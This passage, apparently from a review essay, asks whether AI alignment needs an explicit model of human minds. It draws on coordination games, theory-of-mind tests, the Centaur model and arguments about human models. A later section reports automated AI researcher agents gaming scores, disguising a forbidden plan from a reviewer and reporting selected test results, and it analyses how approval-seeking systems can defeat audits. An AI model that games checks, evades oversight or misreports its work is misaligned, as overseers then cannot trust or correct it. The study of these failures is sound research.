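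Carroll and colleagues describe the self-play agents as "headstrong". In the ring kitchen, these agents usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction, and kept bumping into their human partners until the humans gave way. The agent trained with the imitator could lead or follow.

An inaccurate model of people can also do harm. One planning program treated the imitator's predictions as certain. When it was paired with a second imitator, trained on the other half of the human games, the two often got stuck in loops and scored very little.

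The main result has another possible explanation. The imitator was more erratic than a self-play agent, so its partner may have benefited from practising in a wider range of situations, whether or not these resembled play with people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because training in a population should have brought the same benefit but didn't.

### Practising with 96 artificial partners

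Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, argue that a population of three was probably too small to stay varied. Their own method, Fictitious Co-Play, works as follows:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, so that they can settle on different conventions.
2. Keep three versions of each, from before training, halfway through and the end, which gives 96 partners with different levels of skill.
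3. Train a new agent to score well with all 96, which no longer learn and so can't adapt to it.

The researchers recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with a variety of agents. After every two games, they said which partner they preferred. They earned a bonus of 10 cents per soup, which averaged $6.74 per person, or about 3.4 soups per game across all the agents.

People delivered significantly more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a model that imitated people (p < 0.001 for each). They also preferred it to all three, though the preference over the agent trained with the imitating model was barely significant (p = 0.047). The agent trained with the imitating model again did better than the self-play agent, so a second experiment replicated Carroll and colleagues' main finding.

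The training partners had to vary in skill. When Strouse and colleagues left out the untrained and half-trained ones, their agent delivered 4.7 soups per game with a simulated human, down from 10.6. Its score with real people also fell significantly. An agent that has practised only with experts doesn't learn what to do when its partner stands still or forgets the dishes.

Together, the two studies show that an agent needs to practise with partners unlike itself, and that imitating people is only one way to provide them. They don't show that data on people are useless. The imitator in the second study learned from only half of five recorded games per kitchen, and the agent trained with it had no other partner, while the Fictitious Co-Play agent had 96. Strouse and colleagues also used a human imitator to help choose the size of their population, so human data influenced the design even though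 the agent never trained on them. They suggest combining the two approaches.

Later work supports combining the two approaches. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a model that learns from either artificial players or recorded human games, then generates new practice partners. Agents trained with these partners did better with real people than earlier agents did, whichever source the model had used. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a study of 25 people, who followed several different conventions in the ring kitchen. Only the agent trained on a deliberately diverse set of conventions scored higher with them than an expert human partner did.

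### Clashing conventions or unfamiliar situations

Self-play agents may fail in Overcooked because they reach situations they have never practised, which is a simpler explanation than clashing conventions. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) suspected that a stranger's harmless variations, such as leaving a dish on an unusual counter, led to these situations. They still trained agents by self-play, but started each practice game from a position that had come up when different agents played together.

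| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: score with itself | Ordinary self-play: score with a stranger | Varied starts: score with itself | Varied starts: score with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The "strangers" here were agents trained separately by the same method. Varied starting positions closed most of the gap in Forced Coordination and much of it in the other two kitchens. This is evidence for the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had doubted. But the agents still benefited indirectly from a variety of partners, because the new starting positions came from games between agents that had learned separately.

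Gessler and colleagues then designed kitchens that do require a shared code. In one, only one cook can see the recipe and has to convey it to the other. Self-play agents invented signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. They averaged 154 points with themselves and −55 with strangers, who didn't know the code and delivered the wrong soups. Agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play scored 46 with strangers, which is still poor. The researchers used a fairly small population and did not test any of these agents with people.

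Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested this with a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens. In a trial with 80 people, their self-play agent outscored Fictitious Co-Play in two kitchens, even though only Fictitious Co-Play had trained in them. In 100 newly generated kitchens, where the researchers paired agents only with other agents, Fictitious Co-Play scored zero. Training with a variety of partners had taught it to work with new partners, but only in kitchens it had trained in.

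The self-play agent scored lower with people than an agent trained with E3T, a method that adds random moves to a practice partner and trains the agent to predict the partner's moves. But people rated the self-play agent as more adaptable and less frustrating, and it bumped into them less often. Jha and colleagues think it may have scored lower because it went along with people who were playing badly.

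But practising in many places doesn't always prevent arbitrary conventions. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, studied a game in which two agents score only by meeting at one of two locations. With new partners and new locations, Jha and colleagues' method scored about half as much as an agent trained with both varied partners and varied locations. The combined method also did best when 73 people played Overcooked with the agents, and they rated it the most adaptable.

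Zhang and colleagues had their agent predict what would happen next in the kitchen, which depends partly on what its partner does. They could estimate the partner's skill from the internal activity of one trained agent, and the estimates grew more accurate as the game went on. When such agents played with people, the estimates loosely matched how much experience the people said they had. The agents also acted differently with different partners. In one situation, an agent with a skilled partner put its onion in the nearest pot, expecting the partner to help fill it. With a less skilled partner, it tended to take the onion to a pot that needed only one more, so that at least one soup would get made.

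This resembles a model of a person, but nobody designed it as one, and the agent learned it entirely from artificial partners. It is also crude. Zhang and colleagues say it captures general skill rather than what a particular partner intends to do.

Some of the latest work uses language models, which have learned many human conventions from text and so might need less practice. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a language model writes one explicit set of rules for predicting an Overcooked partner and another for choosing the agent's own moves. Researchers compared this agent with versions that ignored the predictions or left them out. The partners were five kinds of artificial player and one imitator of human play, so the comparison can't show how well the rules would work with real people.

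### Games with a human language

Misunderstandings last longer in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, than in a kitchen, where people can recover from a collision within seconds. Hanabi players see everyone's cards but their own and can give one another only a few simple hints. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess.

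One remedy is to stop agents from relying on such codes. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) describes self-play in which partners practise under different relabellings of the game, such as swapped card colours, so they can't give "red" a private meaning. This helped agents play with strangers, including people, but designers had to specify which features were interchangeable. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) adds that partners without arbitrary conventions still need something else to coordinate on, as when two cooks have to choose the same one of two identical pots.

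Another remedy is for agents to learn human conventions. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports that two Hanabi agents built from records of human games did better with a varied group of people than experts with more than 500 hours of experience did. The experts may have been at a disadvantage because many of them usually play with friends and work out conventions together. It isn't clear how much human data such agents need. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues released only 3,079 human games to encourage researchers to work with less human data.

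Diplomacy depends even more on how people play. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, and each needs allies to do well. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), an agent called DORA, which learned by playing against itself without human data, became superhuman at a two-player version but played the full game poorly with anyone except copies of itself. An unusual move that a copy would recognise as an offer of support can look like an attack to a person.

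Researchers therefore began with human play. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained a model on more than 150,000 human games. Later agents used such a model as an anchor, looking for stronger moves but paying a penalty for departing from what people would do. With a standard penalty of this kind, the agent chooses moves as follows:

probability of a move ∝ probability that a person would choose it × exp(expected score ÷ λ)

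The number λ sets how closely the agent sticks to human play. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B is worth one point more. If λ is 1, the agent chooses B about 23% of the time. If λ is 0.1, it almost always chooses B. Agents built this way can predict people's moves at least as well as pure imitators do, and they play much better.

These agents played without exchanging messages. Cicero, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2022, also negotiated with people in English. It combined a language model with planning that stayed close to human play. Over 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. An agent that had invented its own language through self-play couldn't have negotiated with people.

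### When the stronger chess engine is the worse partner

A machine partner can follow the same rules and conventions as its teammate and still play too well for the teammate to keep up. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Karim Hamade and colleagues paired strong chess engines with weaker ones in team versions of the game. In one version, the partner who makes each move is chosen at random, so the strong engine has to leave positions that the weaker one can handle.

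For example, an engine might choose between a brilliant attack and a solid defence:

| Move | Chance of winning if the engine plays next | Chance of winning if the weaker partner plays next | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
| Defence | 85% | 75% | 80% |

An ordinary engine chooses the attack because it calculates as if it will make all of its side's later moves itself. Hamade and colleagues built engines that allowed for the weaker partner. These engines did better in the team games than a leading conventional engine, although they were weaker at ordinary chess. The weaker partners were engines trained to play like human amateurs, so these results also need testing with people.

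### When variety can replace data on people

Artificial partners can stand in for people when they cover the ways people are likely to behave. The layout of the ring kitchen limits cooks to two sensible directions. If self-play is equally likely to settle on either, the chance that 32 separately trained agents all choose the same one is about one in two billion, so the new agent will almost certainly practise with both.

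Suppose two players need a code that matches ten signals to ten meanings. There are 3,628,800 possible codes, and 32 partners would cover almost none of them. People use only a few of these codes, for reasons to do with their language and history that machines could not discover by practicing with each other. The agent needs either data on people or enough time to work out the code with its partner. A kitchen often allows that time, because each cook can see what the other is doing and easily correct a mistake. But in Diplomacy, an ally who misreads a move may attack before anyone can explain it.

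Variety also helps only if it is the right kind. Separately trained agents may walk in different directions but still all do the same jobs. *PopGen* (2026) paired agents with an artificial cook that served soup but never fetched onions. A self-play agent put no onions in the pot, so there was nothing to serve. An agent trained with the paper's own method, which aims for partners that differ in more meaningful ways, put in about five per game. Fictitious Co-Play agents also concentrated on handling dishes, and did little when their partner was already doing so. Designers who train without data on people therefore still need some idea of how people might differ. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found that practising with a range of less capable partners helped agents work with 40 real people, which again suggests that knowing roughly how partners fall short can be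 enough.

For coordination, these results count against the strong claim, because none of the agents depended on a scientific theory of how people model the world. The best Overcooked agents also had no designed model of human beliefs, which counts against the middle claim for tasks of this kind. The weak claim fits better, because even the agents that never saw human data had to take account of their partners somehow, and Zhang and colleagues could partly see how they did it.

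### A goal that comes with the game

In Overcooked and Hanabi, the designers give the agent its goal and tell the players to pursue the same one. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known and fixed reward function and can't guarantee that an agent will act on its partner's preferences or in their interests.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows that even a simple preference can be enough for this to matter. In a kitchen that offers both onions and tomatoes, a person who dislikes onions might collect only tomatoes. A Fictitious Co-Play agent still added onions to the pot, which produced mixed soups that nobody had ordered. The person was still trying to serve soup, but the agent's training had not included partners with that preference about how to make it.

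Researchers could add partners who prefer tomatoes, and the paper's title suggests such a method. But they would have to think of the preference first, just as Rane and colleagues had to list what a walker might overlook. People at home may also want to use up old vegetables, keep the noise down or let a child do the stirring, and none of these earns points in the game. The 96 partners in Fictitious Co-Play differed in their habits and skill, but they had all trained to deliver as many soups as possible. An agent could learn from them how to work with almost anyone who shares that goal, but not how to find out whether a person shares it.

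## What language models learn about people without a theory

The Overcooked agents had no way to infer that a person at home might want to use up old vegetables or keep the noise down. A language model can suggest both preferences, although nobody listed them for it. Its training text contains recipes, complaints about neighbours and accounts of family dinners, written by people who had these preferences.

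The strongest objection to the strong claim starts from how language models learn. A model that learns to predict human writing has to pick up a good deal about what people believe, want and mean, because these things affect what they write. For example, it will be better at continuing the sentence "She took the long road home because she thought the bridge was" if it tracks her belief about the bridge as well as the bridge's condition. If models learn enough about people this way, alignment doesn't have to wait for a theory of how people model the world, and designers may not need to build in a model of people's beliefs.

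### The case for leaving it to the data

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that knowledge researchers build in by hand helps at first, then holds progress back until general methods with more computing power overtake it. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, as did speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that designers should build in only the methods for discovering them. He would therefore leave out a hand-built model of what the commuter believes about bridges.

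But in Sutton's examples, more computation could improve a clear score, because a chess program wins or loses and a speech recogniser gets the words right or wrong. Alignment lacks such a score, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour alone can't supply one for what a person wants. Sutton's history is a good reason to expect learned systems to predict people better than hand-built ones, but it is little evidence about whether learned systems will act on those predictions as people would like.

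*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) makes this case for values in particular. Barnett was responding to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had long warned that specifying what people value would be hard. In one of their parables, someone wishes for his mother to be out of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. In another, Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room.

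According to Barnett, GPT-4 mostly avoids such mistakes. It usually does what its user intends and gives reasonable answers about which outcomes are good. He argues that anyone can ask it about an outcome and get a verdict about as good as an average person's. This goes beyond claiming that the model understands people, since a model that understood them could still lie or stay silent. He takes GPT-4's verdicts as evidence that specifying human values is easier than MIRI had suggested, but he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about those values.

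Judging outcomes as well as an average person may not be enough for a system that searches hard for the highest-scoring outcome. If the model badly overrates one outcome in a million, ordinary use will rarely encounter it, but a powerful search might find it. The search program in the vault could find actions that only looked good on camera in the same way. Barnett's argument is more convincing for assistants that carry out familiar requests.

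People also seem to cooperate every day without a theory of how others model the world. The commuter's husband needs no psychology to know that she would want to hear about the bridge. *Why Human Alignment Works Without Interpretability* (2025), a personal essay, points out that people can't inspect one another's values, or even their own, and often misread each other. Children learn norms through imitation and correction rather than lessons in abstract moral principles. When people misread each other, they repair the damage through conversation, apologies and sanctions. The essay is mainly about whether people need to see inside AI systems, but these observations also apply to whether cooperation requires a theory of other people.

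The essay also explains where the comparison with AI fails. Correction works when people have roughly equal power, depend on one another and really respond to feedback. A much more capable AI system could resist correction, or only seem to accept it. Societies also had millennia to develop these habits.

### Tests of theory of mind

Psychologists call the ability to track what others believe and want "theory of mind." Small children have this ability, so it isn't a theory in the scientific sense. In a classic test, Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and leaves, and someone moves it to a green one. A child who expects Maxi to look in the blue cupboard has separated Maxi's belief from the facts, as an observer has to do with the commuter and her bridge.

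*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kosinski in which a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. But Ullman found that small changes to such tasks could make models fail. In one story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered as if the person couldn't see the popcorn.

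Both models are now old. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the best current models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, but simple changes to a test's format can still cause them to make mistakes. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) suggests that models handle such changes better when they reason step by step before answering.

A model could pass these tests by matching patterns in the wording, so Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied the internal activity of two fairly small models. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes how they trained simple classifiers on this activity during false-belief stories. The classifiers could recover both what the character believed and what was true. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions seemed to represent beliefs more reliably.

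This is good evidence for the weak claim, because no designer had built in a component to separate belief from fact. It also makes the middle claim less convincing, since part of what Collins and colleagues want designers to engineer seems to emerge from training. But a classifier can find information that a model hardly uses.

*Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* distinguishes literal theory of mind, which is predicting what someone will do, from functional theory of mind, which is acting on that prediction. For example, a model might correctly predict that its partner in rock, paper, scissors will always play rock, and still not play paper. In the paper's experiments, which used simple games and very simple partners, models could predict well but act poorly on their predictions. An assistant with this weakness could explain that the commuter hasn't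 heard about the bridge and still not tell her.

### Predicting people without explaining them

Centaur is a language model trained to predict human behaviour from experimental data. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices, and rewrote each session as text. They then fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict people's choices from the preceding text, which took about five days on a single chip.

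The researchers kept a tenth of the participants out of training and used them to compare Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. They also tried experiments that differed from those in the training data. In the results below, a lower score means the model gave a higher probability to what people did. A score of 0.44 means a typical probability of about 64%, and a score of 0.58 means about 56%.

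| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A task with three options, after training on a similar one with two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, which the training data left out | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

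Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. It also seemed to have learned something particular to people. In a study of simple economic games, it predicted people's responses correctly 64% of the time, but an artificial player's only 35%.

Several groups of cognitive scientists object that a model can predict human behavior without explaining it. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human cognition. Critics quoted in a Science news report (2025) pointed out that it can recall more digits and respond faster than people can.

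Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, add that a theory has to rule out some possibilities. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but Centaur could learn to reproduce that pattern. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found that other language models, given a description of one well-known task and no special training, could predict people's choices in it about as well as Centaur did. They warn against concluding that a machine thinks as people do because it behaves similarly.

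These are serious objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but an AI system can serve the commuter well without thinking like her. If anything, they support the case against the strong claim, because the critics object that a model with no theory predicts people better than the theories do.

How Centaur makes its predictions matters more for alignment. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) found that much of Centaur's advantage came from patterns in people's sequences of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. Centaur beat the specialised models even when the text it was given left out the task.

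Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four tasks with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the specialised models did on all four. The test is a little unfair, because the rest of the text showed people choosing other answers, and a good predictor might reasonably rely on those choices. Centaur also did better with the true instructions, so they had some effect on its predictions.

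But this kind of shortcut could mislead an assistant. An app might correctly predict for months that the commuter will take the long road, because she always does, without representing her belief about the bridge. Its prediction would be wrong on the day she found out that the bridge was open.

### Assistants that resemble people less

The systems people use have gone through post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into a helpful assistant. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared openly available models before and after post-training, using a larger collection of experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses.

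Post-training made models worse at predicting people in almost every comparison. The average effects were small, at 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. But the effect has grown. For Qwen models trained to follow instructions, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the newer models predicted people better before post-training. The effect was largest for experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that training a model to reason correctly may overwrite what it had learned about human mistakes.

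This doesn't show that assistants understand people less well. A maths teacher who no longer makes her pupils' mistakes may still be able to anticipate them, and the study measured how well models predicted people's responses, not how well they would help those people. Zhu and colleagues' finding that instruction training improves how models represent beliefs suggests the opposite. Still, the first study suggests that developers can't assume a better assistant will also model its users better.

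The models were also hard to adapt to individuals. Giving a model information about a participant, such as age, nationality and questionnaire results, made almost no difference to how well it predicted that person's choices. However, Centaur's extra training improved its predictions on tasks it hadn't trained on, with an effect of 0.28. Post-training can therefore make a model more human-like if that is what developers train for.

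### What laboratories do

Leading AI companies do not publish their full methods, but they have described three main ways of aligning models. Preference training is still one of them, and it can use many human judgements. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, released in 2023.

Another approach is to write down principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles. A model then makes some of the comparisons between answers that people would otherwise make. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, with long explanations of the reasons behind its guidance. OpenAI described a related method, deliberative alignment, in 2024. It teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about which ones apply before it answers.

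| Method | What people supply | What it assumes about how people think |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Choices between answers | People usually choose the answer they value more, apart from random slips |
| Written constitution | Principles in ordinary language, often with reasons | Nothing explicit, because the model has to work out what people mean by words such as "harm" |
| Training on reasoning about rules | Rules, and ways to check whether the model applied them | Nothing explicit, because the model has to work out what a user is really asking for |

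Only the method in the first row makes an explicit assumption about human cognition, and that assumption is much cruder than anything in the psychology of mental models. The other two methods put the objection to the strong claim into practice by relying on the model's tacit grasp of language. An instruction to be honest in a constitution would be useless to a system that hadn't learned what people count as a lie.

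### Automated researchers and ten known failures

In August 2026, Anthropic released a study in which AI agents searched for ways to fix misbehaving models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and invented facts. For each one, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model, repeating a cycle:

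1. Read earlier research and the results so far.
2. Propose a training method and write it up.
3. Wait for another model to check that the code follows the rules.
4. Train the target model for about 30 minutes.
5. Receive a score from three to five public tests and try again.

The agents could not train the target on a stronger model's answers. They also had to improve on every test, because a method that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero.

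The agents reduced all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. In each case, the top-scoring method also helped on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they mostly reduced the failures in longer simulated conversations. The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to each spend up to eight hours devising a method. On the seven failures people attempted, the agents' best method beat the best human one. However, only the agents could revise their ideas after seeing results, and their best score was the highest of about 150 attempts.

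In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an earlier system that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards) with little human help.

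None of this needed a theory of how people model the world. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique the agents adapted from published research and improved by trial and error. If the lack of such a theory caused failures like these, they should have been much harder to reduce.

But people had already done an important part of the work: they had decided what counts as sycophancy or deception and built tests for it. If a failure were too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test, the agents would have no target to work toward. The study also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, or whether they hold when an agent works for days. The paper's title, which limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, fits the evidence better than the title of the version on Anthropic's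 blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Few of the ten failures look like misunderstandings. Chen and colleagues define deception as stating something the model "privately knows to be false" under pressure, and sycophancy as giving in to a user's belief instead of holding to the truth. This fits MIRI's reply to arguments like Barnett's, that the AI knows what people want but doesn't care. MIRI once pointed out that people understand that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. On this view, better knowledge of people, whether tacit or theoretical, would leave most of the alignment problem unsolved.

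Betley and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without mentioning them. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. In a second version of the training data, the users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same, but this training did not have the broad effect.

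The two versions differed only in what the user wanted. The model must have been sensitive to that difference, so a simple failure to understand people can't explain the result. It seems more likely that practice in working against users changed how the model treated people in general. But the experiment doesn't show what the model represented about a user when it gave a harmful answer, and its grasp of people may have changed along with its behaviour.

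Anthropic's own agents provided more direct evidence in 2026 when they went beyond what they were allowed to do. Chen and colleagues used a model to monitor 1,601 attempts by the automated researchers and confirmed cheating in 39, some of which involved more than one kind. Anthropic also mentions a separate case it had recently discovered.

| What the agent did | What is known of its reasoning | Did it misunderstand people? |
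|---|---|---|
| Submitted an unchanged method again in the hope of a luckier score (26 attempts) | One agent called this "just a lottery" and the rational thing to do | Unclear. It knew the method was no better, but it may not have realised that the researchers would object |
| Built training data that copied a test's format (10 attempts) | One agent planned to describe the data so that it would look generic | Probably not, since it expected an objection and tried to avoid it |
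| Disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer (8 attempts) | One agent worked out how it could "defend" the plan as something else | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Took test answers from a remote server and reported selected results (the separate case) | Anthropic's summary doesn't describe it | The record doesn't settle it |

The agents in the second and third rows predicted what the reviewer would believe and used that prediction to evade oversight, which is a use of functional theory of mind. The reviewer was another copy of Claude, so this doesn't show how well the agents could have predicted a person. But a more accurate model of people would have helped them hide the plan without giving them a reason to drop it. This danger is one reason some researchers want systems without human models.

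These cases complicate the objection to the strong claim. Current models don't reliably do what people want when nobody is watching, so they don't refute the claim outright. But where there is evidence of why they fail, it seldom points to ignorance about people, which is what the strong claim would lead us to expect.

### Tacit knowledge in unfamiliar situations

Tacit knowledge is most likely to fail when a familiar cue is misleading. The label on a bag usually predicts what a person believes is inside, but not when she can see the contents. A person's past choices usually predict her next one, until she learns something new. In both cases, a model can predict well for a long time without anyone noticing that it relies only on the cue.

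Variety in training reduces this risk. The automated researchers' methods carried over to other tests only when they worked towards several different tests at once. Similarly, Overcooked agents trained with varied partners played better with unfamiliar ones. Still, someone had thought of every situation in these tests in advance.

An explicit model of people's beliefs isn't obviously safer than a language model in a new situation. The joint model in Rane and colleagues' mazes could recognise only the misunderstandings that researchers had listed, and a language model may well identify one they had missed. But people can see which possibilities the explicit model leaves out. To choose between the two, researchers would have to compare them in situations that neither the designers nor the training data had covered. The studies of theory of mind, Centaur and automated research did not make that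 comparison.

In the meantime, it is reasonable to rely on tacit knowledge where people notice mistakes quickly and the mistakes do little harm. If the commuter's assistant wrongly guesses that she wants the scenic route, she loses ten minutes and corrects it. People similarly trust a new colleague with small decisions before large ones. Relying on tacit knowledge doesn't work for an AI agent whose research is too hard for anyone to check, because nobody could tell it that it had misunderstood.

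## Making systems safe without modelling people

An AI agent whose research is too hard to check might be safer if it knew very little about the people checking it. It could still make mistakes, but it would struggle to hide them. Kumar and Garrabrant make a similar argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), which gives several reasons to be wary of AI systems that represent what people approve of, choose or say. They don't consider these reasons decisive, but they want more engineers to try building safe systems without human models.

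### When approval stops being evidence

Their main argument is about audits. Suppose developers want a powerful AI to design public transport for a new city. They aren't sure the system is safe, so they first test it on invented cities. Its plans look sensible and come with persuasive supporting evidence.

If the system knows about transport but not about people, a plan that looks good probably is good. But if it has also modelled what people approve of, the plan may look good only because the system optimised it for approval. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies for a test using past papers instead of learning the subject. Her score then reflects her skill at passing tests more than her knowledge of the subject.

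Suppose a designer draws up 100 plans, 80 of them good, and judges normally approve 90% of good plans and 10% of bad ones.

| Designer | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Chance that an approved plan is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims for quality and knows nothing about the judges | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Aims for quality and knows how to explain good plans to the judges | 80 | 2 | 98% |
| Aims for approval and disguises every bad plan | 80 | 20 | 80% |

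When the designer aims for approval, the audit is useless, because 80% of the approved plans are good, the same share as before the audit. The true share could be lower, since a bad plan that looks good may be easier to produce than a good one.

But knowing about the judges did no harm when the designer aimed for quality. Developers, however, may not know what a well-informed designer is aiming for. If the two well-informed designers in the table are equally likely, an approved plan has about an 88% chance of being good. A designer that knows nothing about the judges can't disguise its plans to win their approval, so developers can be 97% sure that an approved plan is good without knowing the designer's aims.

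Developers who keep adjusting a system until its plans pass may end up with a version that happens to fool them, even if it has no model of people. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this, but they expect the pressure towards plans that fool people to be weaker than in a system with a human model, because developers make such adjustments far less often than that system can adjust its own plans.

### Errors, threats and manipulation

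They also argue from the case of a programming error that reverses a system's objective. The error would make a puzzle-solving system avoid solving puzzles, but it would make a system that tries to satisfy people seek out whatever those people like least.

Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI reported a small case of this in 2019. They were training a language model on human preferences when a code change reversed the sign of the reward. They had told the judges to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. The model could go wrong in this way because its reward contained information about what people found offensive.

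Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about threats. If a system's goals depend on what people value, someone could control it by threatening those things. Taking hostages wouldn't influence a chess program, because its goals don't depend on human welfare.

They also argue that understanding people is close to being able to manipulate them. A system with a good model of human psychology could predict its overseers' mistakes and their reactions to its actions. A small design error could then lead it to exploit people instead of serving them.

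Two further concerns are more speculative. A very detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer. And because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them might develop parts that pursue goals of their own, although Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds little to the risk.

These arguments are mostly about how bad a failure would be. They don't show that systems without human models would fail less often, and such systems might well fail more often in ordinary ways, like the magic broom that floods the room.

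### Why people are hard to leave out

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is hard to see how to make a system useful without modelling people. Someone has to turn a vague wish into an exact task, and exact instructions usually leave out something people care about. Even with a system that could prove any theorem, people would still have to work out how to use the theorems to make life better.

Almost every task also exposes a system to information about people. The data needed to plan a transport system, for example, reveal when passengers work and where they live. Even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever set them. And imitating people may be the best way to build some abilities, in which case developers who avoid it will fall behind. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should decide early whether to model people very well or not at all.

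By 2021, Garrabrant had a different main reason for avoiding human models, which he explained in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who had led the 2019 experiments on learning people's biases from data. Garrabrant thought developers might learn to look inside a system and tell whether it was reasoning about physics or about people. They could then forbid all reasoning about people. If they allowed some of it, they would have to distinguish helpful reasoning from manipulative reasoning, which he thought was much harder.

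Shah agreed that it would be harder. But he thought a system's task mainly determines how much it models people, and that the source of its training feedback matters much less. A system that does physics needs to know little about people, while one that does marketing needs to know a lot.

During the conversation, Shah came to accept that when developers judge a system's reasoning as well as its results, their judgements contain a lot of information about the developers themselves, because there seems to be no standard of good reasoning that is independent of people. Judging the reasoning is still a valuable safeguard, since a system might otherwise reach good results by dangerous means. Shah suggested, with invented numbers, that it might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten and increase it by 1% in a marketing system.

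Human oversight gives a system information about the people who oversee it. Developers who want to keep a system ignorant of people have to give up some of that oversight, which makes them less likely to notice if the system reasons in strange or dangerous ways.

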